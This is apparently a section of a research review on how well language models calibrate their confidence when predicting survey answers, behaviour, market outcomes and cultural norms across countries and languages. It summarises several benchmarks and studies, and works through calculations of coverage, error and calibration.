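*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduced FermiEval, a benchmark that tests models' intervals on rough estimation problems from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition. One problem is to estimate how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The answers are powers of ten, and the models had to give whole-number powers as the ends of their intervals. The problems are not about human behaviour, and the main tests used small, cheap models that are now well out of date.

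When the researchers asked for 99% intervals, the intervals contained the answer only about 65% of the time on average. Coverage hardly changed when they requested more confidence. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's results for its stated intervals and for intervals that Epstein and colleagues built from its token probabilities. The last column is calculated from their explanation.

| Requested level | Coverage of stated intervals | Coverage from token probabilities | Coverage the explanation predicts |
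|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 59% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 62% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 64% |

Epstein and colleagues call their explanation a "perception tunnel". They suppose that a model has a reasonable distribution of possible answers but each time treats a random slice of it as the whole. If the slice holds a share *β* of the probability, an interval covering the central 90% of the slice will contain the right answer 0.9 × *β* of the time. As the requested level approaches 100%, coverage approaches only *β*. With *β* at 0.65, the predicted coverage is close to the observed coverage, given a margin of error of about four points on 500 test questions.

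This fits the levelling-off, but other explanations might too. Whole-number powers of ten are a coarse scale, so a model may have been unable to give a slightly wider interval at 95% than at 90%. That could explain why coverage stayed flat, but not why it was so low. A model that has made a gross error, such as confusing units, will also miss at any confidence level because its whole distribution is in the wrong place. Researchers could test the tunnel explanation further by asking a model the same question many times. If each answer comes from a different slice, the intervals should vary, and their extremes should recover the missing tails. Epstein and colleagues prove this mathematically but do not test it on a model.

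Newer models do better on a different kind of question. Qin and Andriushchenko drew 1,000 numerical questions from news articles, such as the size of the 2025 silver shortage, and let 11 models search older articles before answering. Depending on the model, the 90% intervals contained the correct answer 61.5% to 79.1% of the time, with Gemini 3.1 Pro the highest. In a separate test, intervals widened as the requested confidence level rose from 80% to 95%, but they still contained the answer less often than requested at each level. Models also tended to give wider intervals when their estimates were further off, so the widths seem to have partly reflected how hard the questions were, as they did when Vivalt's models predicted the effects of interventions.

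*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* is more relevant because its questions concern populations, such as what percentage of people in Germany are extremely high in conscientiousness. Coverage was very low, with the models' 95% intervals containing the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 42.6%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 only 9.5%. More reasoning effort widened the intervals but did not significantly improve coverage. On Qin and Andriushchenko's news questions, Opus 4.5's coverage was 65% to 73% at the less demanding 90% level, and more reasoning effort helped.

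Part of this difference may come from the wording. The question about Germany uses the phrase "a 95% confidence interval", which in a survey report normally covers only sampling error. A model could reasonably give the margin of error for a large survey, perhaps two points either way, even if it was unsure of the percentage itself. Vivalt's prompt avoided this by specifying that the interval should include both kinds of uncertainty. The tasks differ in too many other ways to say how much the wording mattered, but a researcher could easily test it by using both prompts with the same questions.

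### Moore's two studies

Don Moore, the psychologist who, with Healy, distinguished the three kinds of overconfidence, registered two studies in 2026 on a website where researchers collect forecasts of a study's results before they publish it.

The first is the Social Science Prediction Platform's *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models*. People and models guessed how others had answered survey questions, as in the American game show *Family Feud*, and then estimated their own and others' performance. The design measures all three kinds of overconfidence on a collective-behaviour task. Forecasts closed on 30 November 2026.

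In the second study, Moore asks people and models for belief distributions. He compares the spread of each with that of the "true distribution", using the mean absolute deviation (MAD), which is the average distance of the values from their mean. A smaller MAD means greater certainty, and a reported distribution counts as overprecise if its MAD is smaller than that of the true distribution. Forecasts for this study closed on 5 June 2026. The platform lists no results for either study.

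The registration of the second study does not define "true distribution", but earlier work that Moore co-wrote suggests a likely meaning. In *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023) had people estimate quantities such as the commuting time of a randomly chosen worker in Philadelphia. The true distribution was the spread of commuting times in the city, taken from census data. If Moore means the same thing, his measure compares the model's distribution with the variation among people or outcomes, which is different from uncertainty about their average.

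### The spread of answers and uncertainty about their average

Suppose the number of hours adults in a country sleep each night is normally distributed, with a mean of seven and a standard deviation of one. A model predicts the sleep of a randomly chosen adult with a normal distribution that has the right standard deviation but a mean of six hours. The reported and true distributions both have a MAD of about 0.8 hours, so the model is not overprecise on Moore's measure. Yet it gives an 80% chance that the person sleeps between 4.7 and 7.3 hours, and only 60% of adults do.

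To be well calibrated, the model has to allow for its own ignorance of the average as well as for the differences between people:

$$\text{total variance}=\text{variance among people}+\text{variance of the error in the average}$$

If the model's estimates of the average are typically off by an hour, its standard deviation should be √(1 + 1), or about 1.4 hours. The 80% range then runs from 4.2 to 7.8 hours, which covers 79% of adults. But the MAD is now 1.1 hours, so this sensible forecast would look underprecise when compared with the true distribution.

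People make the same error as in the first version of this example. Soll and colleagues measured how concentrated people's distributions were, on a scale where 0 means equal probability for every band and 1 means all of it in a single band. In an experiment with 594 participants, the average was 0.44, close to the 0.40 of the real distributions. Given how often the participants' favoured bands were right, the average should have been 0.24. Their confidence averaged about ten points above their accuracy. Participants who learned the true median placed their distributions more accurately but made them no narrower. They seem to have reported how much they thought the world varied without accounting for how little they knew about it.

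The two standards can lead to opposite conclusions. Soll and colleagues describe earlier experiments with gambling-type devices in which people's distributions were wider than the true ones, yet still too narrow to be well calibrated. These people were underprecise by the MAD comparison but overprecise by the hit rate.

Language models often predict too little variety within a group, so a small MAD in Moore's study could reflect that tendency, excessive certainty, or both. A researcher could separate the two by asking the model one question about how people's answers are spread and another requesting a 90% interval for the average. The MAD comparison doesn't work for the second question, or for any question about a national share, because the true value is a single number with no spread, and any distribution that expresses uncertainty would be wider than that. Coverage and the interval score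 still work in these cases.

### Whether giving a distribution changes the confidence

Psychologists have recommended belief distributions to reduce overprecision, because people who fill one in have to consider outcomes they would otherwise ignore. The 90% intervals that researchers calculate from these distributions are usually wider than the ones people give directly. Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that the format itself widens the intervals, because someone faced with ten bands may feel obliged to put a little probability in most of them, including bands that seem impossible. In two of their studies, more than 60% of the people who first marked the bands they considered possible then gave some probability to bands they had not marked.

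Hu and Simmons therefore asked everyone the same question about their best guess, whether or not they had also given a distribution. In five of the ten studies, participants predicted what percentage of the other respondents would, for example, prefer Thanksgiving to Christmas, and in most cases estimated the chance that their prediction was within five points of the correct answer. This is the same task as predicting a national share. People were very overconfident. In one study, only 16.7% of predictions were within five points. In two others, which used different questions, people who had not given a distribution put their chances of being that close at 47% and 50% on average.

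Giving a distribution usually made people slightly more overconfident. In the third study, it raised their estimates of their chances of being right by four to five points, whether they made their best guess before or after giving the distribution, and their predictions were no more accurate. Across the nine studies with a comparison group, most of the differences were in the same direction, though one study found no effect. Confidence did not reliably rise when people only marked which bands were possible. Hu and Simmons conclude that dividing up the probability reinforces what people already believe, since most people put most of it close to their first guess. The effect was small and faded over successive predictions, and the participants were ordinary internet users, not experts.

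It is unclear whether models react the same way. There is some reason to expect that they do, because the distribution stays in the conversation as text the model appears to have written, and models tend to be more confident in answers that appear to be their own. This is easier to test with models than with people, because a researcher can ask the same model the same question in separate conversations, with and without a distribution, and then ask in each how likely the best guess is to be within five points.

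Despite these findings, distributions may still be a good format for models. Hu and Simmons wanted to know what people believe, so an interval that the format had widened artificially was a problem for them. Someone using a model to predict a survey mainly needs intervals that contain the result as often as they should, even if the format is what made them wide enough. But when one model gives a distribution and another gives an interval directly, the format could account for the whole difference in width. The findings therefore rule out the common shortcut of taking the first model's wider interval as evidence that it is less overconfident. On FermiEval, GPT-4o-mini's coverage at the same requested level was 63% or 85%, depending on how Epstein and colleagues obtained the interval.

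The sum of a model's probabilities also needs checking. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, models gave a separate confidence for each of four answer options, only one of which could be right. The four should have added up to 100%, but their total averaged between about 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own. The total may also exceed 100% when a model rates ten bands of a survey result one at a time. Rescaling a total of 200% to 100% halves every number, which could turn an overconfident set of answers into an underconfident one. A prompt that requires the bands to sum to 100% avoids the rescaling but hides the inconsistency.

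Changing the answer format can affect a model's prediction as well as its confidence. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) had models give several estimates of a probability, either alone or with a weight for how likely each estimate was. Asking for the weights raised three measures of error by two to four percentage points. The error was almost the same whether the estimates were averaged using the weights or counted equally, so the request itself made the estimates worse. The tasks were probability puzzles and similar problems with known answers, and Jhang measured errors in the estimates rather than confidence about groups. But a belief distribution is also a list of weighted possibilities, so a researcher who uses one should check whether the model's best estimate gets worse. An interval can become better calibrated just by growing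 wide enough to cover a poorer prediction.

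## How error and confidence vary with the type of scenario

Someone who relies on a model's predictions about groups needs the model to be less confident on the kinds of question it gets badly wrong. Models predict some kinds much worse than others, but most of the studies that show this measured only the error, so we largely have to infer whether confidence is lower on those kinds too.

### Opinions, choices and unpopular beliefs

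SimBench allows the broadest comparison because it puts 20 datasets on one scale. Its score is

$$S=100\left(1-\frac{\text{TVD}(P,Q)}{\text{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

where *P* is the real split of answers, *Q* is the model's prediction and *U* is an even split. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two splits. Suppose people split 70, 20 and 10%, and a model predicts 50, 30 and 20%. The prediction is 0.20 from the real split and an even split is 0.37 from it, so the model scores 45. In practice Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance for the whole dataset, because the formula breaks down when people really do split evenly.

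Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.80, followed by GPT-4.1 at 34.55 and DeepSeek-R1 at 34.52. Most of the 45 models scored below 20, and ten did worse than predicting an even split. Extra reasoning made little difference, and Claude's score fell slightly with it, to 39.46. Larger models did better, and across eight models the scores correlated at 0.94 with results on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge and reasoning, so today's stronger models would probably score higher.

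The models did best on ordinary survey questions about people's opinions and how they see themselves. They did worse on hypothetical choices, such as which gamble to take or whom to save in a moral dilemma. On questions about manipulativeness, belief in conspiracy theories and how funny jokes are, even the best models were often less accurate than a guess that split responses evenly among the answers. Hu and colleagues suggest that training models to behave well makes it harder for them to simulate people who don't. This explanation fits belief in conspiracy theories better than ratings of jokes. It would also lead one to expect poor predictions on a questionnaire about right-wing authoritarianism, but GPT-4.1 scored 61.9 on it.

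A question's subject is also a poor guide to the size of the error. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* tests Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each answer. Jev's estimate of the share of Americans who see men and women as similar was off by 1.9 points for workplace abilities and 23.5 points for parenting. When the prompt added that the respondent was a woman with traditional values, Jev predicted that 19.7% would see the sexes as similar at work. The real figure for such women was 62.4%, so the added detail seems to have triggered a stereotype.

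Neither study tests for overconfidence. Jev returns a separate confidence figure that would have allowed a direct test, but the researchers did not study it.

### Why training towards one answer hurts when people disagree

SimBench also shows that the effect of instruction tuning depends on how much people disagree. A base model has only learned to continue text, and instruction tuning then trains it to follow requests and give answers that people rate highly. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their tuned versions. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed, but the benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and was gone at about 0.8 on a scale from 0 (everyone gives the same answer) to 1 (an even split). For a question with two options, 0.8 is roughly a 75–25 split. Tuning made predictions worse on questions more divided than that.

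The reason lies in what each stage of training rewards. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, and a model gives A with probability *q*. In the first stage, the model learns to minimise

$$-0.6\ln q-0.4\ln(1-q)$$

which is lowest at *q* = 0.6. The penalty becomes enormous if the model gives almost no probability to an answer that 40% of people choose, so it learns to cover both. Now suppose tuning gives the model one point whenever its answer matches the preference of a randomly chosen person. Its expected reward is

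$$0.6q+0.4(1-q)=0.4+0.2q$$

which is highest at *q* = 1. The model does best by always answering A. Companies usually add a penalty for moving too far from the base model, which keeps *q* below 1 but still leaves it above 0.6.

Tuning narrows the answers a model gives as itself, but a tuned model could still report a 60–40 split when asked about the public. Hu and colleagues' analysis suggests that the narrowing carries over to such predictions to some extent. They estimate that tuning directly raised scores by 6.46 points, probably because the models followed instructions better, but lowered them by 1.74 points by narrowing the models' predictions. Base models may also do better on divided questions partly because of ignorance, since a model that knows nothing and predicts a near-even split will be nearly right when people are evenly divided. Whatever the cause, putting too much probability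 on the majority answer is compression, which is not in itself overconfidence.

### Actions and the effects of messages

SimBench's choices are hypothetical, but Li and Ji's climate experiment also measured real behaviour. Participants rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies from 0 to 100. They could also work on an online task to have up to eight trees planted, and the researchers converted the number of trees to the same scale. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku simulated each participant from a short profile.

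The models' predictions for individual participants were off by 24.3 to 26.1 points on average. The two regression methods, which learned from real participants' responses, were off by 23.0 and 23.7. The models' errors were about 15 to 18 points for belief and policy support but 41 to 43 for tree planting. The regressions' errors were similar on each outcome, so none of the methods predicted actions well from these profiles.

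However, the models predicted the effects of the messages less accurately than the regressions did. Their errors were about 9 points, double the regressions', and were again largest for tree planting. Li and Ji then chose the prompt that best reproduced the responses of people who had seen no message, as a researcher without any experimental results would have to. That prompt, which included the responses of six similar participants, made the predicted effects less accurate in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome, and raised Claude's error for tree planting from 8.4 points to 44.2. Across countries, errors in predicting responses were almost unrelated to errors in predicting effects, with a correlation of 0.10.

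Part of the problem may be that the models overstated how closely people's behaviour follows their beliefs. The correlation between belief and tree planting was 0.11 among the real participants and 0.39 among those simulated by GPT-4o-mini. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a prompt that had the models reason from people's values to their beliefs to their behaviour raised GPT-4o-mini's correlation to 0.75 but gave all three models their smallest errors on the effects, 5.4 to 5.8 points. Telling GPT-4o-mini not to assume that people act on their beliefs also made its estimates for tree planting worse for all three messages that Li and Ji tested.

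In another test, Li and Ji rewrote messages to argue the opposite. GPT-4o-mini's predicted effects on belief fell, as they should, but its predicted effects on tree planting showed no consistent change. This points to a more basic weakness, as the model seems to have had little ability to predict how a message changes what people do, even though it could partly predict how it changes what they think.

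Li and Ji did not elicit confidence estimates from these small, older models. The stronger models Vivalt tested forecast each effect directly instead of simulating participants one by one, and their intervals were mostly well calibrated. So models are not necessarily overconfident about effects that are hard to predict.

### Business decisions

In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) report better results on effects. They used 11 models in place of participants in nine experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order or what minimum price to set in an auction. An effect counted as recovered if the simulated data showed it in the same direction as the human data, with a p-value below 0.01. The best model, Qwen 2.5 72B, recovered every effect in seven of the nine experiments, and the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B did so in three.

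Matching the direction of a human effect is an easier standard than Li and Ji's, because a model can get the direction right and the size wrong. In one experiment, people forecasting demand from past figures overreacted to random changes, scoring 0.59 on a scale where a perfectly rational forecaster would score 0. All 11 models also overreacted, but GPT-4 scored 0.16 and Qwen 72B 0.40.

The models were worse at reproducing the variety of human decisions. For Llama 3.3 70B, too much or too little spread accounted for more than 70% of the mismatch with the human data in four experiments. In one of them, people's stock orders varied widely, while even the strongest models' orders clustered on a few values. A company using such a simulation could estimate the average order reasonably well but still be unprepared for unusually large ones.

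The models did worse on experiments in which several people respond to one another. By a count from Zhang and colleagues' results, they succeeded in 37 of 55 attempts (67%) at experiments with a single decision-maker, but only 17 of 44 (39%) at those with several. They did worst on an experiment in which four customers decide in turn whether to buy a product, and each purchase lengthens the wait for the next customer. If some customers know how good the product is, the others can take a long wait as a sign of high quality and a short wait as a sign of low quality.

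No model reproduced both halves of this pattern. DeepSeek-V3 treated a long wait as a possible sign of quality. At a three-week wait, its uninformed customers bought 0.7% of the time if nobody knew the quality and 89.1% if others might. But they nearly always bought when the wait was short, whether or not others might know the quality. GPT-4 made the opposite mistake. The possibility of informed customers cut its purchases at the shortest wait from 100% to 11.7%, but it still treated longer waits mainly as a drawback.

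Zhang and colleagues did not measure confidence. They also left out reasoning models, which might be better at working out what other customers know.

### Herding, bubbles and panic buying

A customer in the queue can learn from what others do. When many people copy one another, small early differences can grow into large ones. The 2006 Music Lab experiment demonstrated this by having people choose among 48 unfamiliar songs in separate online markets, some of which showed how often others had downloaded each song.

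Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the experiment with 13 models playing 168,480 listeners. They used Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare each song's share of recommendations with its share when listeners could not see other people's choices. This measure averages the logarithm of how much each song's share grew or shrank. Seeing the counts caused about nine times as much divergence among models as among people when songs were in random order, and about four times as much when they were listed by popularity.

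More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure when songs were listed by popularity. But in the second half of 15 of the 16 human markets, popularity moved closer to what people chose independently, while the models showed no consistent correction of this kind. The comparison is rough because the people listened to songs and downloaded them, whereas the models read lyrics and made recommendations.

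Financial markets show the opposite error. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) had six models trade a share whose true value was always 14, in an experiment known for producing bubbles among people. The average price across 19 human markets was typically about 21 away from the true value, compared with between 0.7 and 5 in the models' markets. The models were older and each had only three markets, but the difference is very large.

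The simulated groups herded too much over songs but formed bubbles that were too small, so no single correction would fix both errors. Results also depend on how a simulation is set up. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reports that a herd effect from earlier work shrank, and sometimes vanished, when simulated people held a discussion instead of reading a summary of others' choices. In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026), researchers gave some simulated investors a tendency to follow the majority, but with most models these investors did not reliably follow it more than the others did.

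Panic buying would be a harder test because it involves fear as well as imitation. Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, warn that models might predict calm discussion in a crisis where real people would panic. They had eight models write group conversations, which were more positive and repetitive than human ones and contained less disagreement. The models also invented idealised characters, 27% to 62% of whom were professionals, compared with about 10% of the world's workers.

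The warning is plausible, but Bian and colleagues did not test it. Their human conversations were mostly friendly exchanges between pairs of paid online workers, which reveal little about a crowd under stress. No study seems to have compared a language model's predictions of panic buying with real purchases.

In the music, trading and conversation studies, the models acted as members of a group rather than predicting what a human group would do, and the studies did not measure confidence. GPT-5 might herd when choosing songs and still estimate well, and with sensible confidence, how much download counts influence people.

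### Whether flat confidence implies overconfidence on the hard tasks

The evidence on error is much fuller than the evidence on confidence.

| Type of task | Models' errors | Models' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Survey attitudes and self-descriptions | Smallest in SimBench | Far too high for personality and other statistics in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* |
| Divided opinions | Tuned models put too much on one answer | Not tested separately |
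| Actions | Larger than for attitudes | Not tested separately |
| Effects of interventions | Twice those of regressions in Li and Ji's simulations | About right for most of Vivalt's models |
| Herding and bubbles | Too much herding over songs, bubbles too small | Not tested |

One way to fill the gaps is to argue that models are about equally confident whatever the task, so they must be overconfident on the types they predict badly. If confidence really is the same on an easy type and a hard one, then

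$$\text{gap}_{\text{hard}}-\text{gap}_{\text{easy}}=\text{accuracy}_{\text{easy}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{hard}}$$

and the overconfidence gap must be larger on the hard type. But it need not be positive. If a model is within ten points on 85% of questions about attitudes and 50% of questions about actions, 40% confidence throughout would make it underconfident on both.

It is also unclear whether models' confidence stays flat across types of scenario. The best recent evidence that confidence can be flat comes from *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), in which six models judged people's ages from their written answers. DeepSeek V4's confidence averaged 88%, with a standard deviation of only about five points. Claude Fable 5 was slightly more confident when it was right, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. These models were judging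 individual writers, however, and a model whose confidence barely changes within one task might still be less confident on another kind.

Other results suggest that models' confidence does vary with the scenario. Reasoning models' confidence followed difficulty closely on LifeEval, and Vivalt's models tended to give wider intervals for the effects they predicted less accurately.

In the two most relevant tests, models were more overconfident on the task that seems easier. Personality statistics are based on people's descriptions of themselves, which SimBench results suggest are among the easier things to predict, yet the 95% intervals in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* contained the true value less than half the time. The effects of interventions seem harder to predict, yet the intervals in Vivalt's test were mostly about right. Differences between the prompts could explain this, but a large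 error on a type of task is still not enough to conclude that models are overconfident about it. A researcher could test whether they are by adding a confidence question to SimBench, since the same models would then give their confidence on opinions, choices and unpopular beliefs under one prompt.

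## How error and confidence vary with country and language

Language models learn from text, and far more text describes life in the United States than life in Mali. A model may therefore predict American survey results well and Malian ones badly. It will also be more overconfident about Mali if its confidence falls less than its accuracy.

### Everyday norms in 90 societies

The fullest evidence on error comes from the norms study by Eriksson and colleagues. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate how appropriate people in 90 societies find the behaviour in 150 everyday scenarios, and compared the estimates with a survey of 25,422 people.

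The models made societies look much too similar. For a given scenario, their estimates varied between societies only 43% to 49% as much as the survey averages did, or 47% to 54% after allowing for noise in the survey. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. The correlation between a model's estimates and the survey averages across societies was 0.23 to 0.33 for the average scenario. It was higher for kissing and flirting than for talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest this is because people write more openly about cultural differences over behaviour they find vulgar. That is plausible, but the survey covers only 15 behaviours.

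It might seem that the models should simply predict larger differences. But they know so little about which societies are stricter that larger differences would mostly add error. Suppose a model's estimates vary *k* times as much as the survey averages and correlate with them at *r*. Ignoring any error in the overall average, the squared error of its estimates, relative to giving every society the same rating, is

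$$1+k^2-2rk$$

This is lowest when *k* equals *r*. The last column below applies the formula to each model's averages, so the results are only approximate.

| Model | Variation relative to survey (*k*) | Correlation (*r*) | Relative squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.91 |

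For every model except Gemini, the predicted differences between societies were hardly better than predicting no differences. The models' estimates varied less than half as much as the real averages, but by this calculation they still varied too much given their accuracy. It is sensible for estimates to vary somewhat less than the real averages, because a forecaster who knows little about a society should guess close to the world average.

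Models do much better within a single country. Eriksson and colleagues cite an earlier study they did with Karlsson, in which models estimated everyday norms in the United States more accurately than most human participants did. The two results are compatible because some norms hold almost everywhere, such as laughter suiting a party better than a funeral. A model can therefore predict one country's norms well without capturing how that country differs from others.

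When the prompt named no society, the models seemed to default to their own estimates for the United States. Three of the four gave ratings closer to those estimates than to their estimates for any other society, and for the fourth, the United States came second. But these default ratings were not especially close to Americans' survey answers, and between three and 23 other societies were a better match.

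### Development and local languages

Errors were smaller in more developed societies. After correcting for GPT-5's tendency to rate everything in a given society too high or too low, its average error ranged from 0.60 points in its best society to 1.34 in its worst, on a scale five points wide. Across 85 societies, the models' errors correlated at -0.52 to -0.77 with the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of income, education and life expectancy.

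Most of this pattern may be due to two features of more developed societies, rather than to models knowing more about richer countries. Norms in these societies tended to be closer to the average of the other societies, so a model that knew only the world's typical norms would predict them better. Ratings there also differed more from one scenario to another, which probably helped the models because they exaggerated such differences. When Eriksson and colleagues adjusted for both features, most of the link with development disappeared, and in some cases all of it.

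A well-calibrated model would be less sure about societies where it makes larger errors, even if it makes them only because those societies have unusual norms. Eriksson and colleagues did not ask the models for their confidence, so we do not know whether the models were less sure about those societies.

Prompts in the local language helped a little. In a test with 16 societies and 30 scenarios, they reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.11 points and raised the correlation across societies by 0.04 to 0.12. They also led the models to predict larger differences between societies. But in a further test with four countries and their four languages, the predicted differences matched the real ones better for only two of the four models. Algeria and Saudi Arabia are a good check because the survey used the same Arabic questionnaire in both. No model reproduced the difference between them, whether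 prompted in English or Arabic.

The survey is an imperfect benchmark. About 70% of respondents were students, and the samples did not represent whole countries. This probably does not explain the poor results, because students' averages were almost identical to those of the full samples. Asking GPT-5 specifically about university students raised the correlation only from 0.28 to 0.30.

### Confidence about cultural facts

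Two benchmarks measure models' confidence about particular cultures, but they use factual questions instead of predictions about groups. One of them, *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), has 1,064 questions on topics such as customs, beliefs, history and idioms. The questions come from native-language sources in 11 languages, and each has a single verifiable answer. When models reported more than 90% confidence, most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time.

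That is severe overconfidence, but the choice of questions probably exaggerates it, because the selection process favoured questions that models get wrong. Chen and colleagues encouraged question writers to try their questions on commercial models first, and flagged questions that three strong models answered correctly too often, so that reviewers could revise or replace them.

The prompt may also have raised the model's confidence. It began by describing the model as a cultural expert with encyclopedic knowledge, though it then warned against overstating that knowledge. Xu and colleagues found that giving models an expert role makes them more confident without making them much more accurate.

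Gemini 3.1 Pro's expected calibration error (ECE) of 39.1% is puzzling because the model got 67.9% of the questions right in the main test. At that accuracy, it would be overconfident by only 32.1 points even if its confidence were 100% on every question. Gemini must either have been less accurate when prompted to give its confidence or have been underconfident on some questions.

MSQA's calibration curves combine all 11 languages, so they cannot show whether models were more overconfident about some cultures than others. Accuracy varied by language and was not always highest in English. On a scale that combines the share of correct answers with accuracy on the questions attempted, GPT-5.5 scored 66.5 in French, 58.8 in English and 44.5 in Chinese. The question sets also differed in difficulty, so these scores are a poor measure of a model's knowledge of each culture.

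A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. Claude Opus 4.7 gave no definite answer 38.8% of the time, compared with 1.7% for GPT-5.5. It also had the lowest share of wrong answers of the 21 models, at 21.7%. Its scores in Chinese and Thai were far below those of the older Opus 4.6, perhaps partly because it declined especially often in those languages, even when it could have answered correctly.

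*KoSimpleQA* (Ko, Chae and colleagues, 2025) tested open models on 938 questions about Korean culture, each of which at least one of four strong models had failed to answer correctly. The open models often gave confidence near 100% even when they were wrong. Models from Korean developers tended to have a lower ECE than larger multilingual ones. If every model was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence is roughly its accuracy plus its ECE. The last column below gives this sum.

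| Model | Accuracy when it answered | ECE | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCX SEED-14B (Korean) | 33.6% | 61.5% | 95% |
| Kanana 1.5-8B (Korean) | 28.1% | 64.1% | 92% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 28.3% | 70.0% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 15.7% | 71.4% | 87% |
| Qwen 3-32B | 10.6% | 81.9% | 93% |

The Korean models were better calibrated because they were right more often, not because they were more cautious. A model's confidence was a poor indicator of how much it knew about Korea. This partly supports the idea that models stay confident when they lack knowledge, though the evidence comes from different models tested on one culture rather than one model tested on several.

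Ko and colleagues also translated the questions into English. HCX SEED-14B did worse in English but was also much more cautious. It answered 8.5% of the questions correctly, down from 31.6% in Korean, and declined 44.9%, up from 6.1%. When it reasoned before answering in English, it declined only 0.6% and answered 15.3% correctly, so its share of wrong answers rose from about 47% to 84%.

### The same questions in different languages

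In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models the same 7,494 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. The models had to include a phrase expressing certainty or doubt in their answers, such as "It's definitely" or "I think". Proficient speakers rated how much certainty GPT-4o's phrases expressed, and the researchers trained classifiers on those ratings to sort the Llama models' phrases by certainty.

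GPT-4o was wrong in 11% of its strongly worded answers in English and 18% in Mandarin, with the other languages in between. The models also made more mistakes outside English however they worded their answers, so this gap doesn't by itself show greater overconfidence in those languages. The table compares the error rate for all answers, calculated from the models' accuracy, with the error rate for strongly worded answers.

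| Language | GPT-4o, all answers | GPT-4o, strongly worded | Llama 70B, all answers | Llama 70B, strongly worded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19.0% | 11.3% | 33.3% | 35.6% |
| French | 23.7% | 16.0% | 42.5% | 42.8% |
| German | 22.2% | 15.4% | 65.5% | 66.4% |
| Japanese | 22.9% | 14.9% | 54.1% | 53.1% |

GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong less often than its answers as a whole, by about six points in Mandarin and seven or eight in the other languages. Its wording was therefore about as informative in the other languages as in English, and mainly its accuracy varied. For Llama 70B, strong wording was almost no indication of whether an answer was right in any of the four languages, so the languages differed almost entirely in accuracy.

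Some of those differences may come from the translations, since the researchers used machine translation for German, French and Mandarin. The smaller Llama model got only 23% of the German questions right, slightly less than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A fault in the translated questions or in the answer format could partly explain that score.

The share of answers that are strongly worded mistakes also depends on how often a model uses strong wording. GPT-4o used it in 42% of its English answers and 80% of its Mandarin ones. Multiplying these figures by the error rates gives a share of about 5% in English and 14% in Mandarin. In Japanese, by contrast, 59% of its phrases were weak.

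Rathi and colleagues point out that Japanese speakers routinely soften their statements, while Mandarin speakers use more emphatic phrases, and that GPT-4o followed these habits. Its wording therefore doesn't show that it was surest in Mandarin and least sure in Japanese. Readers seem to allow for these habits too. In a separate experiment, people who spoke both English and Japanese were more willing to rely on a Japanese answer than an English one, even when it contained an expression of doubt. This suggests that a phrase such as "I think" doesn't stand for the same probability in every language.

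*Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) compares calibration in English and other languages on exam questions, using numerical confidence scores, which are easier to compare across languages. Translated exams test the effect of language, not knowledge of a society, so a model could be well calibrated on chemistry questions in Swahili but badly calibrated on what Tanzanians think.

### How models use a country's name

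When a prompt names a country, a well-calibrated model should adjust its prediction only as far as the name is informative. *Signal or Spurious Cue?* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models. Each model was given ten survey answers from an anonymous person in one of six countries and gave probabilities for that person's other answers. The prompt named no country, the true country or a random one. Some prompts with a random country included a statement that the label was random and unrelated to the person.

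The researchers measured how far the label moved a forecast towards the answers typical of the labelled country. For a yes-or-no question, their measure amounts to

$$\text{shift}=\frac{\text{forecast with label}-\text{forecast without label}}{\text{share in labelled country}-\text{average share in the six countries}}$$

Suppose 70% of people in the labelled country answer "yes", and the average across the six countries is 50%. If the label raises the forecast for one person from 40% to 44%, the shift is 0.2.

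Explaining where the random label came from made no detectable difference to the average shift, which was 0.214 with or without the explanation. The models should have ignored a label they were told was random. Giving the true country improved predictions, reducing the Brier score by 0.040 on a scale from 0 to 2. Lyu and colleagues already knew that country helped to predict the answers to the seven test questions, so the benefit would probably be smaller on typical questions.

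A model that follows a random label fails to weigh evidence by its quality. Given the name of a little-known country, a model with that weakness might rely on a stereotype as if it were knowledge. The test doesn't show that this happens, because it concerns individual answers and covers too few countries to compare well-documented societies with others, and the researchers did not check calibration. The random labels also did not clearly make forecasts worse on average. With the explanation, they raised the Brier score by 0.011, and the margin of error included zero.

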